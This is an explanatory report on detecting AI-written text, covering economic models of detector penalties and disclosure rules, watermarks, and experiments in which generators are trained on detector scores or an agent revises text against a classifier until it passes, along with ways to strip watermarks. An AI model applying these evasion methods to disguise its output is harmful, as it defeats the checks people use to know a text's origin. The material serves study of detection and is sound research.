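Without a detector, the author writes without AI because the extra quirk in AI text slightly outweighs AI's advantages. With a detector and a penalty above 0.2, the author does best by cleaning up an AI text, which beats cleaned-up text written without AI by 0.1. Everyone now has to remove the quirk, so AI loses its main disadvantage and keeps its advantages.

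Whether this is a failure depends on what the institution wanted. A teacher who hoped the student would write without AI has achieved the opposite, but a search engine that cares only about quality has gained, because the quality of the published text has risen from −1 to +0.5.

### When AI use rises and when it falls

Theorem 1 gives a condition for this to happen. Let V(x) be the most that an author can get from the detected trait, counting quality minus clean-up cost, after starting at level x and cleaning up enough to pass. Some author will use more AI under a sufficiently high penalty if there are two levels above the threshold, x₁ < x₂, such that

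V(x₂) − V(x₁) > Q₁′(x₁)(x₂ − x₁).

The left side is the extra cost of cleaning up the text that has more of the trait. The right side is the quality this text would lose without clean-up. Both are negative, so the condition means clean-up narrows the difference between the two texts. In the example, the left side is −2.1 + 1.3 = −0.8 and the right side is −1.

Theorem 2 gives a nearly identical condition that must hold whenever a detector increases anyone's AI use. The two conditions coincide if each unit of the trait changes quality by the same amount. Jagadeesan and colleagues derive three cases in which a detector never increases AI use:

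- Nobody can clean up a text.
- The detected trait makes a text better, as polish does.
- Each further unit of the trait costs at least as much to remove as the one before (a simplified version of their third condition).

The third case doesn't arise in the example because removing the first unit costs 1.3 and removing the second costs only 0.8. The lower second cost is plausible if much of the work is reading through the text, which takes about as long however many quirks it has. If the second unit also cost 1.3, the author would keep writing by hand.

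The theorem proves that such authors can exist but does not show that they are common. In the example, an author switches to AI only if AI's other advantages add up to between 0.8 and 1. Above 1, the author was already using AI, and below 0.8, the author still writes without it. The text the author would write without a detector must also be above the threshold, either because the author's natural style resembles AI text or because the author already uses AI for part of the work.

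Authors whose own prose passes the detector can move the other way, from AI back to writing by hand. Suppose such an author's prose has none of the quirk and the AI text has one unit, which again costs 1.3 to remove. Without a detector, the author uses AI if its other advantages exceed 1. With a detector and a penalty of at least 0.3, those advantages must exceed 1.3, so authors for whom they are between 1 and 1.3 stop using AI.

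The overall effect therefore depends heavily on false positives. A detector that flags almost no human text, as Pangram did in Nakajima and Mizuno's test, should rarely push people who write without AI towards using it. Readers who treat every em dash as a sign of AI are more likely to do so, because they suspect many people who wrote their own text. The model also covers this informal detection, where the penalty is damage to the author's reputation.

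Jagadeesan and colleagues stress that AI use can rise no matter how severe the penalty is. This depends on their assumption that authors know the exact threshold, so cleaned-up text always passes. In practice, cleaned-up text might still be flagged. If this happened ten percentage points more often to AI text than to human text, any penalty above 1 would outweigh AI's advantage of 0.1. Severe penalties can therefore discourage AI use when clean-up is unreliable, but they also make false positives more harmful.

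They also assume that quality and clean-up costs are separable, meaning each trait contributes its own amount whatever the other traits are. A real edit can affect several traits at once. Removing a stock phrase might lead the author to restate the argument and notice a mistake in it, or it might break a sentence that worked. Another assumption is that removing a given amount of the trait costs the same in human and AI text. Authors may find their own prose easier to edit because they know what they meant, which would make the rise in AI use less likely.

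### Why lower scores don't mean better text

A detector that targets a bad trait can still lower quality. Suppose two authors' own prose has none of the trait, while a full AI draft has one unit of it, which lowers quality by 1. The detector flags text with more than half a unit, the penalty for being flagged is 0.5, and the authors cannot edit the trait out. Both used AI for all of their writing before the detector was introduced, and both now use it for half so that their text passes.

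The first author used AI because it was 1.5 better in other ways and saved 0.4 in effort. The full AI draft was 0.5 better than handwritten text, and the half-AI text is 0.25 better, so quality has fallen. The second author used AI mainly to save 0.8 in effort, and the draft was 0.5 better in other ways. The full AI draft was 0.5 worse than handwritten text, and the half-AI text is 0.25 worse, so quality has risen.

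Theorem 3 shows that at least one author's text gets worse if one of the three cases above holds, at least one undetected trait affects quality, and any available clean-up takes enough effort near the threshold. Under the same conditions, a companion result shows that another author's text improves and a third's stays the same. The loss is easier to see when the detected trait is a good one, because authors can pass by making their text less polished.

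According to Theorem 4, access to AI raises the detected trait or leaves it unchanged for every author, and a detector then lowers it or leaves it unchanged. Jagadeesan and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in the frequency of some words in scientific abstracts, though newer AI models may have caused the fall.

A platform therefore can't judge its policy by counting flagged posts, because that number should fall whether people use AI more or less, and whether their posts improve or get worse. The platform would have to measure quality separately, for instance by asking editors who can't see the detector scores to rate posts from before and after the change.

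### Disclosing AI use or hiding it

Some platforms also let writers avoid the penalty by disclosing that they used AI. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) models a platform that requires disclosure and penalises creators it catches hiding AI use, as Meta's December rule does for realistic media.

Each creator makes one item and pays a commission r. Work made by hand has quality 1, and AI work has quality v and costs less to make. Viewers value an item labelled as AI at a fraction f of its quality. If the platform catches a creator who concealed AI use, viewers also lose trust and value the item at only a fraction k of that. The platform detects AI work with probability d and imposes a penalty p. The three options pay:

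- By hand: (1 − r) − cost of writing by hand
- Disclose: (1 − r)fv − cost of using AI
- Conceal: (1 − r)[d(fkv − p) + (1 − d)v] − cost of using AI

Suppose the commission is 0.3, the trust discount k is 0.8, and a piece costs 0.5 to write without AI and 0.1 to write with it. AI work is as good as human work (v = 1), but an AI label halves its value to viewers (f = 0.5).

| Choice | No penalty, accuracy 0.60 | Penalty 0.3, accuracy 0.60 | Penalty 0.3, accuracy 0.55 |
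|---|---|---|---|
| Write by hand | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Use AI and disclose it | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Use AI and conceal it | 0.348 | 0.222 | 0.2535 |

With no penalty, writers do best by concealing their use of AI. A penalty of 0.3 makes disclosure the better choice, but if the detector's accuracy then falls by five percentage points, concealment is again slightly better. The release of a new AI model could cause a drop that large.

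Creators differ in how much an AI label harms them. Wu and colleagues assume that f is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their formulas then give the share of creators who choose each option.

| Rule | By hand | Disclose | Conceal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, accuracy 0.60 | 6% | 23% | 71% |
| Penalty 0.3, accuracy 0.60 | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| Penalty 0.3, accuracy 0.55 | 33% | 49% | 18% |

The penalty leads some creators who hid their use of AI to disclose it. Others, whose audiences strongly dislike AI labels, go back to working by hand, and they make up much of the change.

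The smallest penalty that ends all concealment is about 0.295 at an accuracy of 0.60 and 0.38 at 0.55. Demotion alone may not be able to impose the second penalty, because demoting an item can't take away more than the item earns. The creator who is hardest to deter would earn only about 0.34 before commission from an item the platform had caught. To deter that creator, the platform would also have to penalise the account.

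### Who gains from a disclosure rule

Wu and colleagues find that a platform should require creators to disclose AI use only when AI's quality and its cost savings are both moderate. In their example, the platform earns 0.251 in commission per creator under this rule, up from 0.218 when it detects and labels AI work itself. Creators' average profit falls from 0.39 to 0.31. They prove that the rule always leaves creators as a group worse off.

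By discouraging AI work, a disclosure rule can raise average quality if that work is worse than human work, or lower it if it is better. With the example's other values unchanged, the platform would earn more by dropping the rule once AI work became about 30% better than human work.

This recommendation follows from the platform's goal of maximising its commission. A newspaper that promises human reporting, or a school that wants its students to learn to write, would have reasons to keep the rule even if a video platform in the model would earn more by dropping it.

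### Where the assumptions change the answer

The detector in this model is as likely to misclassify human work as AI work, so at an accuracy of 0.60 it would wrongly flag 40% of human items. But Wu and colleagues assume that creators can appeal for free and always win, so false positives don't reduce their payoff. Without appeals, and with the same penalty and loss of trust, the expected payoff from writing by hand would drop from 0.20 to −0.052. The creator in the example would then do better to stop writing by hand, even though the rule was meant to protect human work.

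Real detectors don't make both kinds of error equally often. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that Pangram was the only tool tested that could keep its false positive rate at or below 0.5% without losing accuracy. Catch rates vary much more. Visokay and colleagues found that an open version of Pangram and another detector, Binoculars, each caught about 72% of fully AI-generated text on one benchmark. On text that people had written together with AI, Pangram caught 94% and Binoculars 34%.

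If we use those last two figures as the accuracy in the example, with a penalty of 0.3, concealing yields 0.008 against Pangram and 0.386 against Binoculars. Disclosing yields 0.25 with either detector. The same rule would therefore lead nearly everyone in this position to disclose under Pangram and conceal under Binoculars.

The disclosure model also leaves out clean-up. Suppose a creator could use it to lower the detector's catch rate from 60% to 30%. Under the penalty of 0.3, this would raise the payoff from concealing by 0.189, to 0.411, so concealing would beat disclosure if clean-up cost less than 0.161. The penalty makes clean-up more valuable, since the same reduction would be worth only 0.126 without a penalty. A platform that raises its penalty to compensate for a weak detector therefore increases the demand for humanizers.

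Jagadeesan and colleagues, by contrast, leave out disclosure. In their example, the author who used AI text and cleaned it up ended with a payoff of −1.2, while the unedited AI text was worth −1.1. If disclosure removed the penalty, the author would disclose instead of cleaning up as long as the label lowered the payoff by less than 0.1. Clean-up therefore appeals most to writers whose readers dislike AI labels, and a platform could reduce clean-up by making labels less damaging.

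Jagadeesan and colleagues' results favour detectors that are hard to evade, or ones that detect traits that make a text better. The second kind can't increase AI use, but it penalises good writing, and they acknowledge that institutions may not want to adopt it. Wu and colleagues instead advise platforms to match the penalty to how good and how cheap AI has become. Their advice is more useful where a platform can check origin directly, as it sometimes can with watermarked images. For text that writers can easily edit, Jagadeesan and colleagues' model is more realistic, because detection accuracy depends on how writers respond.

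A platform could also stop trying to detect AI. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) assumes that the platform can't tell AI work from human work. In the model, AI produces work at no cost but concentrates on some topics, leaving too much content on those and too little on others. Under one version of the revenue formula, if a topic attracts 10% of consumers, each item on it earns half the normal amount when the topic has 40% of the content and twice the normal amount when it has 2.5%.

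Chaimanowong shows that a platform can increase both human work and its own profit by sharing some of its revenue with certain creators. The platform uses no detector, so writers don't need to disguise AI text. But he assumes that people who use AI make no real effort to steer its output. On a real platform, a writer could ask AI for an article on an undersupplied topic and collect a share of the revenue too.

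## How easily can a text generator learn to avoid a detector?

Laboratory experiments show how much a detector's accuracy and the cost of clean-up can change, though the economic models take both as given. Researchers who train a language model on a detector's scores can usually get its text past that detector, sometimes after only a few hours of training. But the resulting text is often worse, and other detectors may still catch it.

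### The signals that detectors use

Some detectors measure a text's perplexity, which is how improbable each word is, given the words before it, according to a language model. Machine text usually has lower perplexity than human text because it tends to use more probable words. An unusual topic raises perplexity, though. *DACTYL* (Thorat and Caines, 2025) describes a chatbot's answer about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. Those words rarely occur together, and two detectors failed to recognise the answer as machine text.

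Binoculars, an open detector, corrects for the topic by using two language models:

score = log-perplexity of the text under model 1 / cross-perplexity of models 1 and 2.

Cross-perplexity measures how surprising one model's predictions are to the other at each point in the text. For example, an ordinary machine text might have a log-perplexity of 2.0 and a cross-perplexity of 2.5, which gives a score of 0.8. The capybara text might have 2.8 and 3.5, which also gives 0.8. A human text with 2.8 for both would score 1.0. The ratio can therefore distinguish the capybara text from the human one, even though their log-perplexities are the same.

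Other detectors are classifiers trained on labelled examples of human and machine text, as Bayesian spam filters were, but they use neural networks that take word order and context into account. They can fail badly on text unlike their examples. Thorat and Caines trained classifiers with two different methods and tested them on student essays. The conventional method did slightly better on essays from their own dataset. On essays from elsewhere, its lowest false positive rate was 91%, while the other method's was 0.7%, at which it caught 84% of machine text.

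Watermarks are patterns that a developer embeds in a model's output. At many points in a text, several words would do equally well. In a simplified scheme, a secret key divides these candidates into two halves and the generator favours one half. Anyone with the key can then count the favoured words. Human writers don't know the key, so they use favoured words about half the time.

Suppose watermarked text uses favoured words 60% of the time, while human text uses them 50% of the time. A watermarked text with 400 word choices will contain about 240 favoured words, while a human text will contain about 200, give or take 10. Only about one human text in 30,000 would reach 240 by chance. With 50 choices, the expected counts are 30 and 25, give or take 3.5, which is too close to tell the two kinds of text apart. Watermarks therefore work best on long texts that leave the generator many free choices.

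### Using a detector's score as a reward

Reinforcement learning gives each of a model's outputs a numerical reward and adjusts the model so that high-reward outputs become more likely. If the reward rises as a detector's score falls, the model learns to write text that the detector classifies as human. The trainer needs only the detector's scores and doesn't have to know how the detector works or which features of the text matter. Lowd and Meek's simulated spammers used similar feedback to find words that made spam filters more likely to accept a message. But a trained generator can write new evasive text without testing each message.

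A low detector score is a poor goal by itself because gibberish can achieve it too. Researchers therefore usually train the model to maximise

average reward − β × distance from the original model,

where the distance measures how much the model's word probabilities have changed. A small β allows more evasion but also more damage to the text.

Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*. They had Llama-2, a small open model from Meta, write pairs of continuations to the same opening, and trained it to prefer the one a detector scored as more human. They measured the effect with AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen machine text a higher AI score than a randomly chosen human text. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

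Training a text generator to evade a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 reduced the detector's AUROC from 0.84 to 0.63. GPT-4 rated the new text about as fluent as the old, although human raters seemed to find it slightly worse. With a weaker penalty for drifting from the original model, AUROC fell to 0.28, which means the detector usually scored machine text as more human than text written by people. GPT-4 then picked the new text in only 41% of comparisons.

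The effect on other detectors was uneven. The model that lowered the AUROC of OpenAI's classifier to 0.63 also lowered the AUROC of Originality, a commercial detector, from 0.99 to 0.69. Originality uses a similar kind of neural network to OpenAI's classifier, which may explain the large drop. The AUROC of DetectGPT, which measures predictability, stayed at 0.81, and GPTZero's rose slightly, from 0.57 to 0.63.

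Nicks and colleagues also trained a chat model to write stories that evade Originality. With its threshold set to flag 1% of human stories, Originality caught 89% of the model's stories before training, 32% after one round and 23% after a second. Their conclusion that people should stop using such detectors was too broad to apply to later products, since some of the detectors they tested barely beat guessing on short texts even before a model was trained to evade them. But the training method works with any detector that returns scores.

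### Evasion and damage in two 2026 experiments

In *StealthRL*, Ranganath and Ramesh (February 2026) trained a small language model to rewrite machine text. The reward depended mostly on the scores of two detectors (OpenAI's old classifier and the predictability-based Fast-DetectGPT) and less on whether the rewrite kept the original meaning. They then tested the model on 14,656 machine texts, which it rewrote once each without consulting any detector. They set every detector to flag 1% of human texts.

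The average catch rate across four detectors fell from 45% to 2.4%. Two of the detectors, Binoculars and a classifier called MAGE, were not used in training. Binoculars' catch rate fell from 36.7% to 0.2%, and MAGE's from 84.3% to 8.9%. Binoculars was only a partly independent test, because it measures predictability, as Fast-DetectGPT does. MAGE performed best of the four. It still gave most rewritten texts higher AI scores than most human texts, but few of those scores crossed the strict threshold. When Ranganath and Ramesh loosened the threshold so that MAGE flagged 5% of human texts, it caught 27% of the rewrites.

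The rewriting also damaged the text badly. The table compares StealthRL with milder methods on the same four detectors. Mutual entailment is a language model's estimate of how likely it is that the original and the rewrite imply each other. A small OpenAI model rated the writing quality.

| Treatment of the machine text | Average catch rate | Mutual entailment | Quality (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
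| None | 45.0% | 0.99 | Not rated |
| Ordinary paraphrase | 28.4% | 0.97 | 3.78 |
| Rewriting by a model trained against one detector | 20.3% | 0.83 | 3.15 |
| StealthRL | 2.4% | 0.32 | 2.51 |

Ordinary paraphrasing, done without using a detector, removed over a third of the detections and kept nearly all the meaning. StealthRL removed most of the rest, but its rewrites often changed the meaning. That would matter little to a spammer who only needs to fill pages, but a company that wants its product described correctly would have to check every text.

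StealthRL's text was also unusually unpredictable, which a detector could use. Binoculars' AUROC fell to 0.055, meaning that a rewritten text looked less machine-like to Binoculars than a randomly chosen human text about 94% of the time. The rewritten text's perplexity had risen from 27 to 149. An operator who knew this could also flag text that is too unpredictable, and would catch many of the rewrites until somebody trained a new model to evade that rule.

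Tommasel and Rodriguez (2026), in *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab*, trained a generator, SHADE, to write evasive text from scratch. They entered it in a September 2026 contest that tested each team's text on detectors the teams hadn't seen. For training they used their own version of one of the previous year's best detectors. The reward depended only on that detector's score, but they also penalised drift from the original model. Without that penalty, the generator repeated the same words over and over.

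Before the model was trained, the detector classified one of its 66 texts as human. After training, the detector classified 65 as human, partly because SHADE could write several drafts per task and keep the one with the lowest score. With a single draft, 39 of the 66 passed. The two versions that Tommasel and Rodriguez entered in the contest came sixth and seventh against its unseen detectors, in the middle of the ranking. They think the model learned to exploit their particular detector rather than to write more like a human.

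The average text also shrank from 551 words to 374. The share of distinct words fell from 48% to 41%, even though shorter texts normally have a higher share. Repeated three-word phrases became more than twice as common. Tommasel and Rodriguez didn't measure whether the texts still made sense or did what the task asked.

StealthRL may have transferred better because it trained against two types of detector. The studies used different tests, so their results can't show whether this is the reason.

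### Detectors that held up

Jabarian and Imas found much stronger detection in their August 2025 comparison of detectors. They had four language models write passages to match 1,992 human ones from before 2020, including news, blogs, novels and reviews. They then ran every machine passage through a commercial humanizer. The ranges below cover all combinations of genre and language model.

| Detector | Human passages flagged | Machine passages missed | Missed after the humanizer |
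|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% to 0.8% | 0% to 2% | 0% to 5% |
| Originality | 0% to 2.2% | 0% to 4.5% | 2% to 21% |
| GPTZero | 0% to 2.4% | 0% to 7% | 26% to 77% |

Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each detector and genre using the same passages they tested, which makes all three products look more accurate. But Pangram's results don't depend on that choice. When they capped its false positive rate at 0.5% across all genres, it still missed less than 0.4% of the unaltered machine text. The humanizer also changed what some passages said. It turned a general remark about respectful language into a claim that a "Council of Mayo Clinic" had made a recommendation in 2017, which the original didn't mention.

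Newer models were still detectable in May 2026, even when asked to imitate a particular person. In *Beating the Style Detector*, Maier, Zaiss and Bayer (2026) used two texts that each of 81 people had written without AI. They showed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 one of each person's texts and asked for new ones in the same style. By a standard measure of style, the imitations were closer to the person's other text than were AI drafts that the person had edited. Yet a simple classifier, trained on texts by other people, separated the imitations from human writing with an AUROC of 0.95 for Opus and 0.93 for GPT-5.5, compared with 0.97 for the edited drafts.

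Much of the signal for GPT-5.5 was just text length, since a classifier that used only length reached 0.88. For Opus, length was almost useless (0.52), so the classifier must have detected something about its style. A classifier trained to recognise Opus also worked on GPT-5.5, which suggests that the two models' writing has some features in common.

A detector with an AUROC of 0.93 can still miss most machine texts if a platform sets it to spare human writers. If the scores of human and machine texts both followed bell curves of equal width, it would catch only about two-fifths of machine texts while wrongly flagging 1% of human texts.

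Maier and colleagues also tested what happens when the writer can see the score. They took the five Opus texts that the classifier was most confident about and had an AI agent revise each one repeatedly, showing it the new score each time. After 20 revisions, two texts passed as human, a third came very close, and all five scores were still falling. The sample is tiny, and nobody checked the revised texts on another detector, but the attack needed no training.

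### Do these studies conflict?

These studies disagree mostly because they tested different attackers against different detectors. Nicks and colleagues, Ranganath and Ramesh, and Tommasel and Rodriguez all trained a model on a detector's scores. Jabarian and Imas tested Pangram against a ready-made humanizer, which may never have been trained against Pangram. None of these studies trained a generator against Pangram, so its success against one humanizer doesn't show that it would detect text from a generator trained to evade it.

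The training experiments also used weaker detectors. Three of StealthRL's four detectors caught only 20% to 39% of unaltered machine text, so evading them is poor evidence that a generator could evade a good detector. One of the three was OpenAI's 2019 classifier. Jabarian and Imas found that a smaller classifier of the same type wrongly flagged 31% to 78% of human passages, depending on the genre.

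The evidence on humanizers still conflicts. Karr and colleagues also used one, and fewer than 4% of their rewritten abstracts still triggered the detectors, while Pangram caught at least 95% of humanized text in every category that Jabarian and Imas tested. The gap could arise because Karr and colleagues worked a year later, because they used scientific abstracts, or because their humanizer was probably a different one or a newer version. Running the same humanized texts through versions of the same detector from different dates would show whether humanizers have overtaken Pangram or whether abstracts are unusually hard.

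Retraining the detector could also reverse the result. Thorat and Caines report that Pangram's developers look for texts that confuse their detector and retrain it on them. They compare this to the fight against social media bots, where researchers have worked since about 2010 without expecting any one detector to last. But Nicks and colleagues argue, in effect, that each new detector gives attackers a new target for training. If so, the outcome depends on which side adapts faster, as it did with spam filters.

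### A ceiling on detection from one text

Some researchers have argued that detectors must eventually lose. In *Can AI-generated text be reliably detected?* (2023), Sadasivan and colleagues prove a limit that applies to every possible detector:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

The total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is the largest possible gap between a detector's catch rate and its false positive rate. If TV is 0, the two kinds of text are statistically identical, and if it is 1, a perfect detector exists.

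To prove the bound, suppose a detector wrongly flags a share x of human texts. The share of machine texts it catches can then be at most x + TV, capped at 1. AUROC is the area under the curve of catch rate against false positive rate, so it can be at most the area under this limit, which is 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible catch rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
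| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

If the total variation distance between human and machine text is 0.2, even the best possible detector would miss almost four-fifths of machine text if it could wrongly flag only 1% of human texts. Sadasivan and colleagues expect this distance to shrink as language models get better at imitating people.

A good detector's results put a lower limit on TV, though the formula doesn't give its current value. If a detector catches 99% of machine texts and wrongly flags 0.5% of human ones, TV must be at least 0.985 for those texts. Pangram did at least this well on the unaltered passages in Jabarian and Imas's study. By the same formula, the AUROC of 0.95 for Opus implies a TV of at least about 0.7. A detector's failure shows only that this detector is bad, because a better one might exist, so StealthRL's results can't show that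 the ceiling has fallen.

TV also depends on which texts we compare. Model developers usually want clear and helpful text rather than an exact copy of human writing, so better models need not bring TV close to zero. Training against detectors could reduce TV, but it could also make machine text differ from human text in a new way, as StealthRL's high perplexity suggests.

### Judging many texts from one source

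Chakraborty and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that the ceiling applies to each text separately. A detector can combine several texts from the same source, and if TV is above zero, enough independent texts make detection almost certain.

Suppose the total variation distance between machine and human text is 0.2, and a detector flags 60% of machine texts and 40% of human ones. The detector is nearly useless on a single text. But if we flag a source when the detector flags most of 15 texts from it, we flag 79% of machine sources and 21% of human ones. With 101 texts, the figures are 98% and 2%.

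In *DeGenTWeb*, Sichang Steven He and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to websites. They collected 10,000 sites from 2014 and made 1,172 artificial ones by replacing the main text of old pages with machine text. They ran Binoculars on each page and trained a simple classifier on the spread of each site's scores. In nine out of ten trials with one page per site, the classifier missed at most 15.2% of machine-written sites and wrongly flagged at most 0.7% of human ones. With 15 pages per site, those limits fell to 1.5% and 0.12%. The classifier also rarely flagged sites where a model had only polished human text.

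But many sources don't supply enough text. He et al. sampled about 1.3 million sites from a public web archive, and only 9% had 15 suitable pages. A new LinkedIn account or a student with one essay would also supply too little. A spammer can also spread texts over many accounts, which makes it harder to tell that the texts share a source.

Combining texts doesn't help if the detector keeps making the same mistake. One site that the DeGenTWeb system wrongly flagged hosts the Bible, which is predictable to language models because their training data often includes it. The same could happen to a person whose natural style resembles AI. Combining texts relies on the detector's errors being independent, but errors on her posts wouldn't be, because all the posts share her style. If a detector flagged 60% of them, a majority rule over 101 posts would have a 98% chance of labelling her a machine.

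Evasion can make a detector mistake AI text for human writing. The version of Binoculars that Ranganath and Ramesh tested rated StealthRL's rewrites as less machine-like than human text. Combining results from fifteen such pages would only make a site-level system more likely to classify them as human-written. Binoculars also fails on text from the newest models, as He and colleagues acknowledge, and they estimate that a commercial detector that catches this text would cost over 300 times as much.

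### Looking at structure instead of words

A detector can also look for features that survive rewording, such as the order of the points, the kind of evidence and the way a text addresses its readers. In *SlopShape*, Madler (2026) tested this on 2,250 company blog posts from before ChatGPT. Five language models wrote their own versions from a short brief of each post. Another model then answered fixed questions about the structure of every post, and a classifier learned from 176 of these structural features.

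The classifier scored 97.0 out of 100 on companies it hadn't seen in training, measured by macro-F1, which averages performance on human and machine posts. It still scored 96.1 after each language model had reworded its own posts. By contrast, paraphrasing cut DetectGPT's detection rate from 70.3% to 4.6% in a 2023 test that Madler cites. The structural features also correctly identified the source of 68.6% of posts, compared with 17% for guessing among the six sources. The AI posts tended to share a few common structures, while human posts more often had rare ones.

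But the rewording changed only the post's words and left its structure alone. A generator could also train against a structural detector. It might then learn to include unusual evidence and a less predictable argument, which could make the text better, or it might just shuffle the sections and add made-up anecdotes. Structural detection is also slow, since Madler's method needed 11 calls to a language model for every post.

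### Watermarks and the choice of generator

Watermarks became much more common in 2026, partly because of European law. Since 2 August, the EU's AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable way where technically feasible. About 190 companies and organisations had signed a voluntary code on these duties by the end of July, according to a European Commission count reported in Arkolith's *Claude Text Watermarks Move AI Compliance Into Copy-Paste*. Signatories don't necessarily watermark text, and some may not develop language models at all.

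Anthropic's help page says that Claude models launched on or after 2 August support marking from the start, and that the company is working to add it to older models. The watermark covers all text from supported models, including text that customers generate through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. The United Nations University says that it applies worldwide, and that Google uses its SynthID watermark on text as well as images, audio and video. Users can't turn Claude's watermark off, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg.

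Claude's method builds on a version of SynthID for text that Google DeepMind published (Simons, 2026, *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text*). It uses low-stakes choices between words and adds no hidden characters. The mark remains detectable after copying or light editing, but detection can fail when a passage is short or mostly factual (Kanchwala, *Anthropic Explains How Claude's New Text Watermark Works & Flags Its Limitations*). According to Madler, Anthropic acknowledges that completely rewording the text removes the mark. In the simplified scheme, for example, replacing half of the 400 chosen words without knowing the key would reduce the expected count of favoured words from 240 to 220, which about one human text in 40 would reach by chance.

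Platforms also need a way to check for the watermark. Anthropic offers a detection service to selected users, such as companies that the Act requires to check their own Claude output, and plans to widen access. Opening the service to everyone would let any platform look for Claude's watermark, but it would also give evaders the feedback they need to train a text generator to avoid detection. Restricting access protects the watermark, but most platforms then have to rely on style to detect AI text.

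Even a reliable watermark shows only a text's origin. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code*, notes that it can appear on human writing that Claude has edited. A feed that demoted all watermarked posts could therefore penalise someone who had their own ideas and asked Claude to correct the English, like the type C authors in Hullman's example.

Someone determined to hide AI use can choose a generator that doesn't watermark its text. Nicks and colleagues noted in 2024 that watermarking works as a general defence only if every strong model has it, so a single strong model with freely available weights is enough to defeat it. Whoever runs such a model controls how it selects words and can leave the watermark out.

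Suppose a platform cuts the reach of watermarked posts by 80% and finds the watermark 95% of the time. Watermarked posts keep 24% of their reach on average. If the writer switches to an unmarked model whose text the platform's ordinary detector catches 20% of the time, as Pangram did with Muse-Glimmer, the posts keep 84%. The writer gains by switching even if each reader values the new text only 30% as much as the old. The watermark would then mostly catch people who don't know about it or have no reason to hide, and the platform would need other signals for everyone else.

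## Has public writing changed to avoid detection?

Generators can learn to avoid a detector in the laboratory. Researchers looking for the same change in published writing have mostly studied scientific papers, which carry dates and exist in large archives. Several words that readers associate with AI have become rarer in these papers since 2024, but newer language models also use some of those words less. Scientists also had little reason to worry that a feed would show their papers to fewer people. They risked suspicion from reviewers and readers instead.

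### Words that rose and then fell

Marker words are words that language models use much more often than people do. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) measured how fast they spread through scholarly databases. Between 2022 and 2024, "delve" rose by 1,360% and "underscore" by 1,062%, while "investigate" rose by 8.9%. The markers also began to appear in the same papers. The correlation between "underscore" and "pivotal" was 0.03 in 2022 and 0.45 in 2024, as we would expect if people had used a language model to write or edit only some of the papers.

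In March and April 2024, two papers drew attention to certain words as signs of ChatGPT. In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) tracked how often such words appeared in nearly 1.3 million abstracts posted between 2018 and 2024 on arXiv, a site where researchers share papers. The use of "delve", "intricate" and other well-known markers began to fall in April 2024, while the use of "significant" and "additionally", which ChatGPT also favours, kept rising.

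Geng and Trotta think authors stopped using words that had become known as signs of ChatGPT. Other researchers had attributed the fall in these words to GPT-4o, a new OpenAI model, but the fall began before its release in May. "Significant" is so common that using it doesn't reveal that an author used ChatGPT, and fewer people had heard that ChatGPT overused it. The paper that reported this overuse had 11 citations when Geng and Trotta counted, compared with 58 and 87 for the two better-known papers.

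The timing is good evidence that GPT-4o didn't start the decline, but another change in the models could have. Anthropic had released Claude 3 in March, for example.

Jagadeesan and colleagues searched the whole vocabulary, whereas Geng and Trotta studied words others had already picked out. In each of five trials, Jagadeesan and colleagues sampled 3,000 computer science abstracts a month from 2013 to 2025 and compared nine overlapping three-year windows, the last of which began in October 2022. For each window, they picked the 100 words whose frequency in the second year was least likely given their frequency in the first. They used a language model to sort these into style words and topic words, and a fixed rule to identify those whose frequency rose and then fell. Far more style words rose and fell in the last window than in any earlier one, while the number of topic words that did so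 changed much less.

Any search for unusual jumps will find some words that soon fall back by chance. This should happen at about the same rate in every window, so the earlier windows show roughly how much of the fall to expect from chance. Part of the difference may still be that AI had pushed up more style words than usual, so more of them could fall. The pattern matches Theorem 4, in which a detector lowers the trait it targets, but newer models could also have produced it.

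### The case for newer models

*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) looked at similar data and came to the opposite conclusion from Geng and Trotta. It analysed the full text of 14,262 papers from CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction, going back to 1982. Of 17 published markers, 11 had more than doubled from their 2021 and 2022 level by 2024. By 2026, only six were still above double that level.

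| Uses per 10,000 words in CHI papers | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Delve" | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| "Underscore" | 0.12 | 0.83 | 1.23 |

Earlier studies had named both markers as signs of AI, so if authors were avoiding words that give AI away, we would expect both to become less common. Kosch and colleagues think the models in use by 2026 had stopped producing some markers, while authors went on using AI as before.

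The rise in dashes is further evidence against widespread avoidance, since an author who wanted to look human had good reason to remove em dashes. Dashes of all kinds between words rose from 1.21 per 1,000 words in the 2025 CHI papers to 2.08 in 2026, more than in any earlier year. This is a single year's figure, and a change in how the publisher produced that volume might explain part of it. But Pew Research Center found a similar rise on webpages published since ChatGPT's release. Between early 2024 and early 2026, em dashes rose from 5.3 to 11.2 per 10,000 words, while words from a list of typical AI vocabulary stayed at about 26.

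*An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) provides more direct evidence because it also tested what the models write. The Korean words for "contribute", "emphasize" and "explore" peaked in 2024 or 2025, then fell back towards their earlier trend. A 2024 OpenAI model produced these words the most, while 2026 models produced the words that were still rising in 2026. The test covered only five models and two styles of prompt. The fading words had also stood out the most in 2024, so some would probably have fallen back anyway.

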